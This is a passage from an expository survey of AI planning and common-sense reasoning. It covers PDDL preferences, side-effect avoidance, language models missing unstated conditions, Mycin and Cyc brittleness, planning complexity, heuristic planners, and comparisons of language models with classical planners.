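The planner abandons the crates at a weight of 0.5 and delivers them at 2. Keyder and Geffner showed in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2009) that even a planner that doesn't support preferences can do this simple calculation. It needs an extra action for abandoning each preference, with the same penalty as breaking it.

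Choosing the weights is harder. The modeller has to decide how many extra steps to accept to avoid a late crate, and make similar decisions about fuel, noise and the driver's lunch break. Making everything an absolute constraint avoids these comparisons but may leave no plan that satisfies them all. Constraints also have exceptions. A rule against leaving crates in the street, for example, should not apply if the truck is on fire.

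Each constraint also needs a predicate, here *damaged*, and every operator that can damage the parcel must include that predicate in its effects. If one operator omits it, the planner may produce a plan that satisfies the constraint in the model but delivers broken glass. PDDL3 is therefore good at expressing conditions that people have already identified, but it doesn't help them find the ones they missed.

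### Side effects and the state of the world

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed two general rules to replace the open-ended list of unstated conditions. A "dont-disturb" condition forbids a plan from making certain facts false, and a "restore" condition requires a plan that makes them false to make them true again by the end. They worried that a program told to free disk space might delete files that have no backup. A single dont-disturb condition can protect every such file without naming any of them, though somebody still has to write that condition.

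In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues made the problem a standard topic in AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, calling it "negative side effects". In their example, a robot that has to move a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way. They point out that an objective covering only part of the environment can amount to indifference about the rest, and note a resemblance to the frame problem. One could penalise every change, but a robot that minimised all change might also stop other people from changing things, such as the depot staff moving their own parcels.

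Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) brought the question back to symbolic planning in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. They count a change as harmful if it makes other agents less able to act or reach their own goals. Parking a truck across a loading bay would count, but parking it in an empty corner would not. An ordinary planner can minimise such harm if the modeller encodes it as a penalty. The modeller has to describe the other agents and what they might want, instead of listing every bad outcome.

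Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a program could infer unstated conditions from the state of its surroundings. People have usually been acting in a place for a while before a robot arrives, so the state of the place reflects what they care about. If a vase stands intact in a busy room, people have probably been walking round it.

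Their method considers possible sets of preferences, which they write as θ. For each, it simulates how a person with those preferences would have acted in the past, and works out how probable the present state s₀ would then be. By Bayes' rule:

P(θ | s₀) ∝ P(s₀ | θ) × P(θ)

Suppose a depot holds ten fragile crates, none with anything on top. If the staff didn't care about stacking, each crate might have had a 30 per cent chance of ending up under another, so the chance of finding all ten clear would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If they did care but made a mistake with 1 per cent of crates, that chance would be about 90 per cent. A program that started by treating the two possibilities as equally likely should now assign a 97 per cent probability to the staff caring, assuming the crates are independent evidence.

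Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. A robot told only to reach a door learned to go round a vase. In another test, the robot had no instructions but found apples in a basket and learned to pick more, because someone must have put them there.

The inference works only for things that people's behaviour has affected. If nobody ever walks near the vase, its survival is no evidence that anyone values it. The inference can also fail when people dislike something but haven't got round to changing it, such as a broken forklift in the corner. The researchers also wrote by hand both the features used to describe the world and the model of how actions change it. Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced these with learned versions in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) and tested the result on simulated robots.

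### How well language models supply unstated conditions

Language models are trained on text about potatoes, vases and fragile crates, so they might supply the unstated conditions without anyone listing them. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four recommended walking. The car has to be at the car wash, which the user didn't mention because no person would need to be told.

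A right answer to this question doesn't prove much, because a model might recommend driving whatever the errand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. In one pair, for example, they changed a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. A model that takes the condition into account should change its answer. They tested ten models, including these:

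| | Followed the condition when it applied | Followed it when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters, though the comparison favours the raters because the questions were selected based on their agreement. All ten models applied conditions that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Wu and Liu saw some models make a similar mistake in planning problems by inventing preconditions.

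The ten models most often failed on conditions that require an object to be present, like the car at the car wash. Across the models, answers respected these conditions 73 per cent of the time, compared with at least 92 per cent for every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

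Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven open models and measured how strongly each preferred walking. The preference faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only shifted the balance towards driving, and six of the models switched to driving at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. This suggests that the models treat the condition as something to trade off against convenience, like a PDDL3 preference with too low a weight, when it should be an absolute constraint.

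The models often have the missing knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as one that involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. Because the researchers kept requests that a model had already failed, the results don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The researchers then returned to cases where four of the models had identified the problem but complied anyway. When asked directly about the underlying fact, without the distracting task, each model gave a sound answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

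One possible remedy is to tell the model to check for unstated conditions before it answers. Wu and colleagues found that instructing a model to verify that a task is feasible substantially raised scores for both models they tried it on. But every request in their test was impossible, so a model that had become more likely to reject requests in general would also have scored better. When Li and colleagues asked four models to list the necessary conditions before answering their paired questions, none became reliably better at telling the two versions apart. GPT-5.4 missed about as many real conditions as before and applied absent ones 5 percentage points more often.

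The instructions given with the question also affect the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 20 trials when its only instruction was a short reasoning procedure. When the same procedure was placed inside longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in 6 of 20 trials with one prompt and in none with another. The sample is small and covers a single question, but an agent that books deliveries will usually have long instructions too.

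## Brittleness outside the modelled domain

Many hand-built programs gave confident answers to cases their builders had never considered. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called such programs brittle, meaning that they were difficult to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

### Mycin and the cholera patient

McCarthy's main example was Mycin, the expert system that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Doctors entered the patient's symptoms and test results, the suspected bacteria and the site of the infection, and Mycin recommended antibiotics. When doctors used it as intended, it scored better than medical students and practising doctors, and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases.

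If a user told Mycin that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of dehydration from the diarrhoea long before the two weeks were up. McCarthy assumed that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too and would look elsewhere for advice.

Mycin had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death. No rule could compare the length of a treatment with the time the patient had left to live. The program chose drugs for cholera by the same rules it used for other infections, and nothing in it marked the case as different.

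Mycin could detect words missing from its vocabulary. If a user entered an organism that researchers came to understand only after the program was finished, such as the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease, Mycin replied "unrecognized response". Cholera was more dangerous because its vocabulary included the word, but the program lacked the knowledge that a doctor would connect with it.

Planners have the same weakness. Suppose a dispatcher has to send a horse from Paris to London and enters it as a parcel. The planner returns the usual plan to load, drive and unload, with no stops for water. The plan is valid because every precondition holds, but validity only means that the plan works in the model, and the model does not include the horse's need to drink.

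A program can report high confidence in a wrong answer when it is used outside its domain. *The Promise and Limitations of AI* (Lenat, 2019) describes a program that diagnoses skin diseases. It asks whether there are spots on the body, what colour they are, and whether there are more on the trunk than elsewhere, then diagnoses measles with 92.71 per cent confidence. In an earlier version of the example, the program is diagnosing a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

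If the score is a probability, it assumes that the case is a patient. Since only patients can have measles, the full calculation is:

P(measles | answers) = P(measles | answers, patient) × P(patient | answers)

The program calculates the first factor and treats the second as 1. If half the cases with these answers were rusty cars, the correct figure would be about 46 per cent. If the input also showed that the case was a car, the correct figure would be zero.

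### Coverage, gradual failure and noticing failure

The word "brittle" covers three properties that can vary separately: how many kinds of case a program can handle, how suddenly its answers get worse beyond them, and whether it detects when this happens. A delivery planner that covers only France and rejects every other address has narrow coverage and fails abruptly, but it detects when an address is out of range. Another planner might cover all of Europe but treat the Channel as a road without detecting the error. A human driver with an unfamiliar address might fail more gradually, by reaching the right town and asking for directions.

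A simple check can sometimes detect a case outside a program's domain. If Mycin had accepted only infections of the blood and the membranes around the brain, it would have rejected the cholera case, even if its programmers had never thought of cholera. But such a check can only use information the program collects. If a meningitis patient also had an unrelated condition that made the usual drug dangerous, the check would miss it unless Mycin's questions covered that condition.

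A planning agent can also notice failure by comparing its predictions with what happens. Shakey's monitor did this after every step. Such a check would have helped when a truck reached a closed road, but it would have done less to protect the horse, which might already have been ill by the time anyone opened the truck.

Extending an expert system's coverage can take more than adding rules. In 1987 McCarthy asked Doug Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum whether someone could teach Mycin about events in time, and that bacteria are organisms, or would have to rewrite it. He guessed that it needed a new foundation, but that people could move the old rules onto it more or less intact. Lenat was already building what he hoped would be such a foundation for expert systems in general.

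### The breadth hypothesis

Lenat proposed to overcome brittleness by giving programs the general knowledge that people share. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) compare an expert system's competence to a high plateau that ends in a cliff, because the system performs well within its domain and fails abruptly outside it. People have limits too, but their competence is broader and declines more gradually because they can fall back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge runs out.

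Their example is an engineer trying to repair an unfamiliar circuit. The engineer can use general electronics, draw on experience with the manufacturer's other products, or treat the circuit like water pipes and look for leaks and breaks. If all that fails, turning the device off and on, or hitting it, may help. Each method is weaker than knowing the circuit, but better than nothing.

Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed the breadth hypothesis, that intelligent performance often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. They admitted having less evidence for it than for the older claim that expert programs need a lot of specialist knowledge.

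General knowledge could help a program handle situations that its specialist rules don't cover. Suppose somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base of a milling machine. A person can work out that the machine will still do for large parts, but that small ones might fall through. A factory scheduling program can't work this out if it represents the machine only as available or unavailable. With knowledge of holes and sizes, it might still give useful answers.

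A program could also use the same knowledge to detect cases outside its domain. If the skin-disease program contained the facts that only living things get diseases and that cars are not alive, it could reject the car without a special rule. The two uses need different evidence, since a program might be good at detecting absurd cases and still be no help with unfamiliar ones.

Analogy was the more speculative part. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) compare medicine to war, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. If the program had a military rule about using infiltrators but no medical counterpart, it could propose a medical rule and make most of the substitutions itself. They hoped analogy would speed up the entry of knowledge as well as help with unforeseen problems.

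### Building Cyc

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. His team went through encyclopedia articles, mainly to record what the writers assumed readers already knew. The first article was a short entry on coke, the fuel used to extract metal from ore. It omits the assumption that the metal is worth more than the ore and coke that go into it, without which the process makes no economic sense.

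Lenat and colleagues were surprised by how often the missing knowledge concerned economics and human motives. To follow a pair of sentences about Napoleon dying on St Helena and Wellington being saddened, a program has to infer that Wellington was still alive and heard the news. That inference depends on knowing that what famous people do is widely reported, especially to their rivals.

The team estimated that a one-volume encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph a day and 200 working days a year, that came to 150 person-years. In 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that after the first few thousand articles they would need only about one for every ten articles.

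Lenat and Feigenbaum put common knowledge at about a million concepts. One estimate comes from multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each, which gives 900,000. For another, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky assumed that people store four new items an hour from birth to adulthood, which gives about 800,000 over 200,000 hours. Both estimates depend on guessed rates, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a program would need between 20 and 50 per cent of the total.

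They expected people to enter this knowledge by hand for about a decade, after which the program would have enough of it to learn much faster by reading, and later by doing its own research.

Liu, in *Cyc*, a critical history published in 2025, gives the eventual size and cost:

| | Size | Effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles | 150 person-years | No figure |
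| Estimate in 1987 | Under 1 million concepts | About 200 person-years | $50 million |
| Progress by 1995 | About 100,000 concepts and 1 million assertions | About 100 person-years | No figure |
| Total in Liu's history | 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years | $200 million |

The 1995 figures come from *CYC* (Lenat, 1995). Half the effort estimated in 1987 had produced about a tenth of the concepts. Lenat considered the exact number of concepts unimportant, partly because Cyc could combine terms. For example, it could refer to liquid nitrogen without a separate entry. But the later total far exceeded the estimate, with ten times the effort and four times the money, before adjusting for inflation.

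The final cost works out to less than $7 per assertion, which is cheap for a statement that a trained person has written and checked. If Cyc had fixed brittleness in expert systems generally, $200 million would have been a bargain, given how much DEC saved with XCON alone.

### How Cyc recorded the limits of its knowledge

Cyc's builders found that almost every common-sense statement has exceptions. For example, Lenat notes that people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treated most statements as true by default and placed each one in one or more contexts, which listed assumptions such as good light and healthy people. A context for total darkness could contain the statement that nobody can see anything.

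Unlike Mycin, Cyc used contexts to record explicitly where each piece of knowledge applied, so in principle it could detect that it was about to use a statement in the wrong setting. But someone had to write down each context's assumptions, and the qualification problem applies to those as much as to the preconditions of an operator. A context for driving might assume good light and a sober driver without mentioning ice.

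Cyc's builders also stopped giving most statements numerical confidence scores. Lenat argued that nobody knew the true probabilities, and that builders of expert systems adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Cyc instead compared the arguments for and against a conclusion. This avoided false precision such as the 92.71 per cent for measles. However, a program can only weigh the arguments its knowledge base supplies.

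### What Cyc did in use

The best early example of Cyc noticing errors is a prototype for checking databases. Lenat describes personnel records in which employees appeared to have been hired before they were born, or were listed as their own emergency contacts. An ordinary program could catch either mistake if a programmer had thought of it, but Cyc was meant to catch such errors using general facts about people and time. Lenat gives no figures for how many errors the prototype found or how often it raised a false alarm.

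Cyc's later clients included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. At the clinic, Cyc helped turn researchers' questions about heart patients into database searches. The researchers wrote in restricted English and chose among the interpretations Cyc offered.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that commercial projects at Lucid, a company set up to sell applications of Cyc, still needed interviews with specialists. It also describes a possible case of insider dealing that Cyc identified. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed that they had sat next to each other several years earlier.

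The inference is a good example of common sense, because the chart doesn't show who knows whom. But a programmer working on insider dealing could also have written a rule about neighbouring desks. To find out whether Cyc's breadth helped, one would have to count the useful connections that such a programmer would have missed.

Lenat had some evidence that the general knowledge was useful. He said that about 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the Cleveland questions were in its knowledge base before the project. If so, reusing them left the clinic's engineers with much less to write when building the system, but the figure doesn't show how Cyc handled questions that nobody had anticipated.

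### Critics and defenders

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith criticised the proposal in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He thought Lenat and Feigenbaum relied too heavily on explicit statements, and that a statement's meaning depends on how someone uses it and in what setting. In his view, an intelligent system also has to take part in the world it reasons about. Cyc's contexts partly addressed the point about settings, but not the rest of the objection, because Cyc's knowledge of water, for example, still consisted of statements about it.

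Liu concludes that Cyc has not reached maturity and may never do so, and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence. Liu also blames the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that took over the project. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) similarly suggests that other researchers may have ignored Cyc because it was a closed system. Because Cycorp was secretive, the lack of published successes is weaker evidence of failure, but outsiders also had little reason to believe the company's claims.

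In 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning. He had high hopes for both in the next ten years, but the rapid learning he expected never began.

Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways to represent context and reason at scale, have affected most people's lives. He may well be right, but a project can produce useful techniques even if its central hypothesis is false.

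Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argue that language models produce plausible answers that aren't necessarily correct. Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of each piece of knowledge, so they think trustworthy AI will need to combine the two approaches. Being able to inspect each step is an advantage. But Mycin could explain its reasoning too, and a doctor would still have had to notice that its explanation for the cholera patient did not mention dehydration.

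Gary Marcus had earlier been more cautious about Cyc. In 2015 he and Ernest Davis, who was also sympathetic to symbolic methods, wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of its abilities and limitations. Researchers have remained interested in the goal despite doubts about the project. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, a group of 32 researchers, set out plans for a new resource in the same spirit in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025).

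### The test that was missing

In 1985, Lenat and colleagues proposed a good test, which was to connect Cyc to expert systems and other programs and measure how much those programs improved. But they also explained in advance why the programs might not improve. Cyc might still be too small, or the programs might have to be written inside it. They did not say how large Cyc had to be for the test to be fair, so a failed test could not count against the hypothesis.

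A stronger test would have used a medical expert system and three sets of cases chosen by outsiders: ordinary infections, unusual ones like cholera, and non-medical cases like the car. The researchers would have run the system alone, with Cyc, and with a few hundred extra rules written by a doctor at about the same cost as connecting it to Cyc. They would have counted correct answers, harmful answers and refusals separately. If Cyc had improved only the refusals, it would have helped the system notice cases outside its domain without making its failures more gradual.

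The researchers could also have repeated the test with a quarter, half and all of Cyc's general knowledge. If the breadth hypothesis is right, scores on the unusual cases should rise as more of that knowledge is included. In Project Halo, the nearest published comparison, Cycorp could not show that its much larger knowledge base had helped, but the test was a chemistry exam, which mostly tests knowledge inside one field.

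The number of new entries per article would also have helped show whether common sense is finite enough to write down. A fall to one entry for every ten articles, as the team guessed, would have suggested that it is. If each new subject had continued to require dozens of entries, no feasible amount of hand-coding would have been enough.

### Learned systems outside their training data

Lenat and Feigenbaum were more wrong about how to acquire broad knowledge than about its value. They dismissed the hope that a program with a big enough neural network could learn from scratch. Lenat later argued that statistics could not determine whom "they" refers to when police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". Language models trained on large amounts of text now routinely resolve such pronouns, without anyone having written down what police and demonstrators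 usually want.

A learned system can still be confident about cases unlike any in its training data. Suppose a haulier trains a simple model to choose between a van and a truck by weight, using parcels of up to 120 kg. The model might learn this formula, where w is the weight in kilograms:

P(truck) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = (w − 80) / 10

The model gives "truck" a probability of 88 per cent for a 100 kg parcel and 98 per cent for a 120 kg one. For a 500 kg piano, the probability is almost exactly 100 per cent, although the haulier has never moved a piano and may need a crane. The model is most confident about the item least like its training data because its only possible outputs are "van" and "truck", and the piano's weight is far above the dividing line.

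Hand-written rules can hold up better than learned methods when the data change. When researchers at IBM compared the two on Indian addresses, the expert rules did better outside the region that supplied the training data. One plausible reason is that a person writing a rule can draw on knowledge of addresses elsewhere in the country, which a method trained on one region's addresses doesn't have. The result is less informative about large language models, whose training text covers far more than one region. It does show that brittleness depends on the information a system was given, and not simply on whether people wrote its rules or it learned them.

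In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested the world models implicit in neural networks they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks gave valid routes almost every time, but when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, the success rate dropped to 67 per cent. The maps they reconstructed from the networks' answers contained streets that do not exist.

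A hand-built planner can easily handle a closed street. In the truck domain, someone deletes road(Paris, London), and the planner immediately looks for another route. An explicit model can handle new combinations of the facts it has terms for, however unusual, but it has trouble with a new element, such as a horse, for which it has no suitable terms. The taxi networks failed on a change that the planner's terms cover completely.

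In 2025 Vafa and colleagues reported a similar result for physics. They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, it did not apply Newton's law of gravitation. It seemed to have learned shortcuts that worked for orbits but not for related tasks.

These networks were small and narrowly trained, so the results don't carry over directly to the largest language models. Those models write valid plans for many new planning tasks, though they do worse when researchers replace the names in a task with meaningless ones. A language model is also unlikely to mistake a car for a patient, because its training text describes both.

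Language models have far more general knowledge than Mycin had, but they don't always use it to recognize a bad case before they answer. The models that went along with Wu and colleagues' impossible requests often had the information that ruled those requests out. Cyc's builders had hoped that a program with enough common sense would use it to catch its own mistakes.

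## Search and inference costs in large models

A planner with a complete and correct model can still run out of time or memory before it finds a plan. Describing a larger delivery problem takes only a few more lines of PDDL, but the number of states and actions grows much faster than the description.

### How a delivery problem grows

A problem with n fluents has up to 2ⁿ states, since each fluent is either true or false. The original truck problem has five fluents: two for the truck's location, two for the parcel's, and one for whether the parcel is in the truck. They allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but only six are physically possible, because the truck must be in one of two cities and the parcel must be in one of those cities or in the truck.

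Suppose the haulier now has 10 trucks, 100 parcels and 50 cities:

| Fluent or operator | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| at(truck, city) | 10 × 50 | 500 |
| at(parcel, city) | 100 × 50 | 5,000 |
| in(parcel, truck) | 100 × 10 | 1,000 |
| drive(truck, from, to) | 10 × 50 × 50 | 25,000 |
| load(parcel, truck, city) | 100 × 10 × 50 | 50,000 |
| unload(parcel, truck, city) | 100 × 10 × 50 | 50,000 |

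The 6,500 fluents allow 2⁶⁵⁰⁰ combinations, or roughly 10¹⁹⁵⁷. Of these, 50¹⁰ × 60¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁹⁵, put each truck and parcel in exactly one place. A planner never needs to visit them all, but blind search is still impractical because, if 50 actions are possible in every state, there are almost 10¹⁷ different sequences of ten actions.

Most planners begin by grounding the operators, which means writing out a separate action for every combination of objects. An operator with k parameters over m objects has up to mᵏ such instances. The haulier has 160 objects and *load* has three parameters, so *load* has up to 160³, or about 4 million, instances. PDDL's types reduce this to the 50,000 in the table by ruling out instances such as loading a city into a parcel. Planners can also discard drives between cities with no road, because no action builds one. If each city has roads to four others,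 only 2,000 of the 25,000 drives remain.

Each extra parameter multiplies the number of instances of an action. If *load* also had to name one of 20 drivers and one of 10 loading bays, it would have 10 million instances. A modeller can sometimes reduce the number by splitting an action in two. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) counts b³ − b² actions for moving b blocks directly from one place to another, or 990,000 for 100 blocks. If a robot arm picks up a block in one step and puts it down in the next, 2b² actions are enough, or 20,000, but plans have twice as many steps.

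### Planning in the worst case

No algorithm is likely to solve every planning problem quickly. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even when the operators are already grounded. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size, such as n², however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Planning therefore has a polynomial-time algorithm only if every problem in PSPACE has one, which hardly anyone expects (Helmert and Röger, *Planning and Optimization*, 2025).

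The first half of the proof shows that planning needs little memory. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To find out whether such a plan exists, a program can try every state as a midpoint and check whether it can reach that state in half the steps and the goal from there in the other half. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps are left. At any moment it stores one midpoint for each of the n levels of splitting. For the haulier's 6,500 fluents that takes about 5 megabytes, but the program would practically never finish.

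The second half of the proof turns any computation that uses limited memory into a planning problem. The fluents record what is in each memory cell and what the machine is about to do, and the operators carry out its steps. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input, so a fast general planner could be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

Bylander's result holds even when each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects, as *drive*, *load* and *unload* do. He found some restrictions that guarantee a fast solution, such as allowing no preconditions, but few useful domains satisfy them. Researchers still haven't settled the exact difficulty when every operator has one precondition and one effect, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026).

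Richer models are even harder to plan with. Helmert and Röger note that most versions of planning with numerical quantities are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case, even with unlimited time.

Bylander's results, which he called "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", concern the hardest problems that anyone can write in the notation. Many practical problems are much easier. For example, it is easy to find a plan for stacking blocks or delivering parcels, though finding the shortest one is hard. A planner can reach any arrangement of blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up. If roads connect all the haulier's cities, a single truck can deliver the parcels one at a time.

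### The price of an expressive language

Logical reasoning has a similar problem. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argue that the more a language can express, the harder it becomes to work out what follows from statements in it. A database is fast to query because it lists definite facts. First-order logic can also state that some parcel on a truck is damaged without specifying which one, but no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it follows from the others.

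Leaving facts unspecified can require a lot of computation because a program may have to consider each possibility. If a dispatcher knows only that a parcel is in either Lyon or Dijon, there are two cases. With 20 such parcels, there are over a million.

Adding a single operator to a description language can make reasoning in it much harder. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, studied how long a program needs to determine whether one described class must include another. In their basic language, the time grew with the square of the length of the descriptions. They then added an operator for narrowing a relation, so that a description could refer to a truck's urgent parcels as well as its parcels. This made the task co-NP-complete, which means that almost certainly no method is fast in every case.

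Before the addition, the program could compare two descriptions piece by piece, but afterwards it might have to combine pieces. For example, if all of a truck's parcels are urgent, and all its urgent parcels are fragile, then all its parcels are fragile, but neither statement implies this on its own.

Levesque and Brachman accepted that a program might work well on most questions, but they worried that a robot trying to work out where its umbrella is could get stuck on a hard piece of logic. Nobody could say what an average question looked like, so there was no guarantee that this would be rare. Others, including Doyle and Patil, objected that restricting a general language until reasoning is always fast makes it unable to express things that applications need. Bylander agreed with them about planning, because STRIPS is already a restricted language and would need much harsher restrictions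 to guarantee speed.

### Ignoring deletions

Planners became much faster in the second half of the 1990s. Graphplan and Satplan, which search a compact structure built from the problem, were orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. HSP, by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, instead searched through states, guided by a heuristic, which is an estimate of the distance to the goal. Earlier programs for puzzles such as Rubik's Cube used heuristics designed for one puzzle, but HSP computed its own from the operators.

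Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, describe the method. The program ignores every deletion, so that facts never become false again. A truck that drives from Paris to London is then in both cities. This makes the problem easier because no action can undo another's work. Finding the shortest solution even to this easier problem is NP-hard, so HSP estimates its length:

1. Every fact that is true in the current state costs 0, and every other fact starts with an infinite cost.
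2. For each action whose preconditions all have finite costs, the program adds those costs together and adds 1 for the action itself. Each fact the action adds gets this total, unless it already has a lower cost.
3. The program repeats the second step until no cost changes.
4. The estimate is the sum of the costs of the facts in the goal.

For the original truck problem, where the only road leads from Paris to London, the costs are:

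| Current state | in(parcel, truck) | at(truck, London) | at(parcel, London) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After loading in Paris | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After driving to London without the parcel | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |

The goal is at(parcel, London), so the last column is the estimate. Loading the parcel lowers the estimate from 3 to 2, while driving away empty makes it infinite. The planner therefore loads the parcel first and avoids the dead end without exploring it.

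The estimate is often wrong. If there is a road back and the truck also has to finish in Paris, the real plan has four steps, but the estimate is still 3 because, without deletions, the truck never stops being in Paris. With two parcels to deliver, the real plan has five steps, but the estimate is 6 because HSP counts the same drive once for each parcel. Hoffmann and Nebel corrected this second error in *The FF Planning System* by building a plan for the problem without deletions and counting its actions, which gives 5.

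At the 1998 planning competition, HSP solved 82 of the 140 problems in the first round, while its three rivals solved 63 or 64 each, but it was often slower and its plans were often longer. Two years later, Hoffmann and Nebel's program, FF, performed best of the fully automatic planners. It solved one problem with 50 blocks in 1.27 seconds, while a rival took 892 seconds. In the delivery domain, FF rarely had to look more than two steps ahead to find a state it estimated to be closer to the goal, however large the problem.

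But *The FF Planning System* also reports that FF failed on about a third of the large block problems, all of which the slower rival solved. One reason is that FF's estimate ignores the facts that an action makes false, so an arm that has picked up a block still counts as empty and can seemingly hold a whole pile. Hoffmann and Nebel explained that the method worked so well elsewhere because almost none of the standard test domains was particularly hard. In nearly all of them, a program could in principle find some plan in polynomial time.

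The idea spread quickly, and 7 of the 11 general planners at the 2002 competition used estimates of this kind, according to *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*. HSP's estimate still works well on small problems. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested ways of predicting how many steps a problem needs without solving it. On problems needing at most 12 steps in three domains, HSP's estimate had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan, compared with 0.40 for a neural network they had designed for the purpose.

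### What planners can handle now

The tasks that Corrêa and colleagues generated for their comparison with language models give an idea of current sizes, with up to 477 blocks in the block problems and 470 passengers in the lift problems. The longest plans found by LAMA, a widely used planner that also relies on heuristics, had 1,194 steps for blocks and 1,438 for lifts. Planners usually solve such tasks within seconds, if they solve them at all. However, size is a poor guide to difficulty. LAMA solved all 45 lift tasks but only 10 of the 45 in which robots paint floor tiles, where its longest plan had 62 steps.

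A planner can fail on a problem with too many objects before its heuristic can help. *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances* (2020) reports that popular planners cope badly with hundreds or thousands of objects because they ground every action first. Planners that skip grounding had trouble with the search instead. *MinePlanner* (2023) reports that one such planner used up 250 gigabytes of memory on even the easy versions of building tasks in the game Minecraft.

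Many of those objects may be irrelevant to the goal. If only three of the haulier's 100 parcels have to move today, a planner that ignores the other 97 has 3,000 possible loading and unloading actions to consider instead of 100,000. In the 2020 work, a neural network was trained to predict which objects matter, and this helped on problems with hundreds or thousands of objects. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (2026) still describes the growth of the grounded search space as the central bottleneck in large environments.

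### Language models on the same tasks

Gemini 3.1 Pro won the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, in which the language models had one attempt at each task and no tools, while the three planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Of the 360 tasks, the planner LAMA solved 204. The other two planners, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, were winners of the 2023 planning competition and solved 227 and 234.

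The researchers also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, so that *drive* might become "xq7". This makes no difference to a planner, but it prevents a language model from using what it learned about driving.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Making sandwiches for children | 23 | 44 | 40 |
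| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
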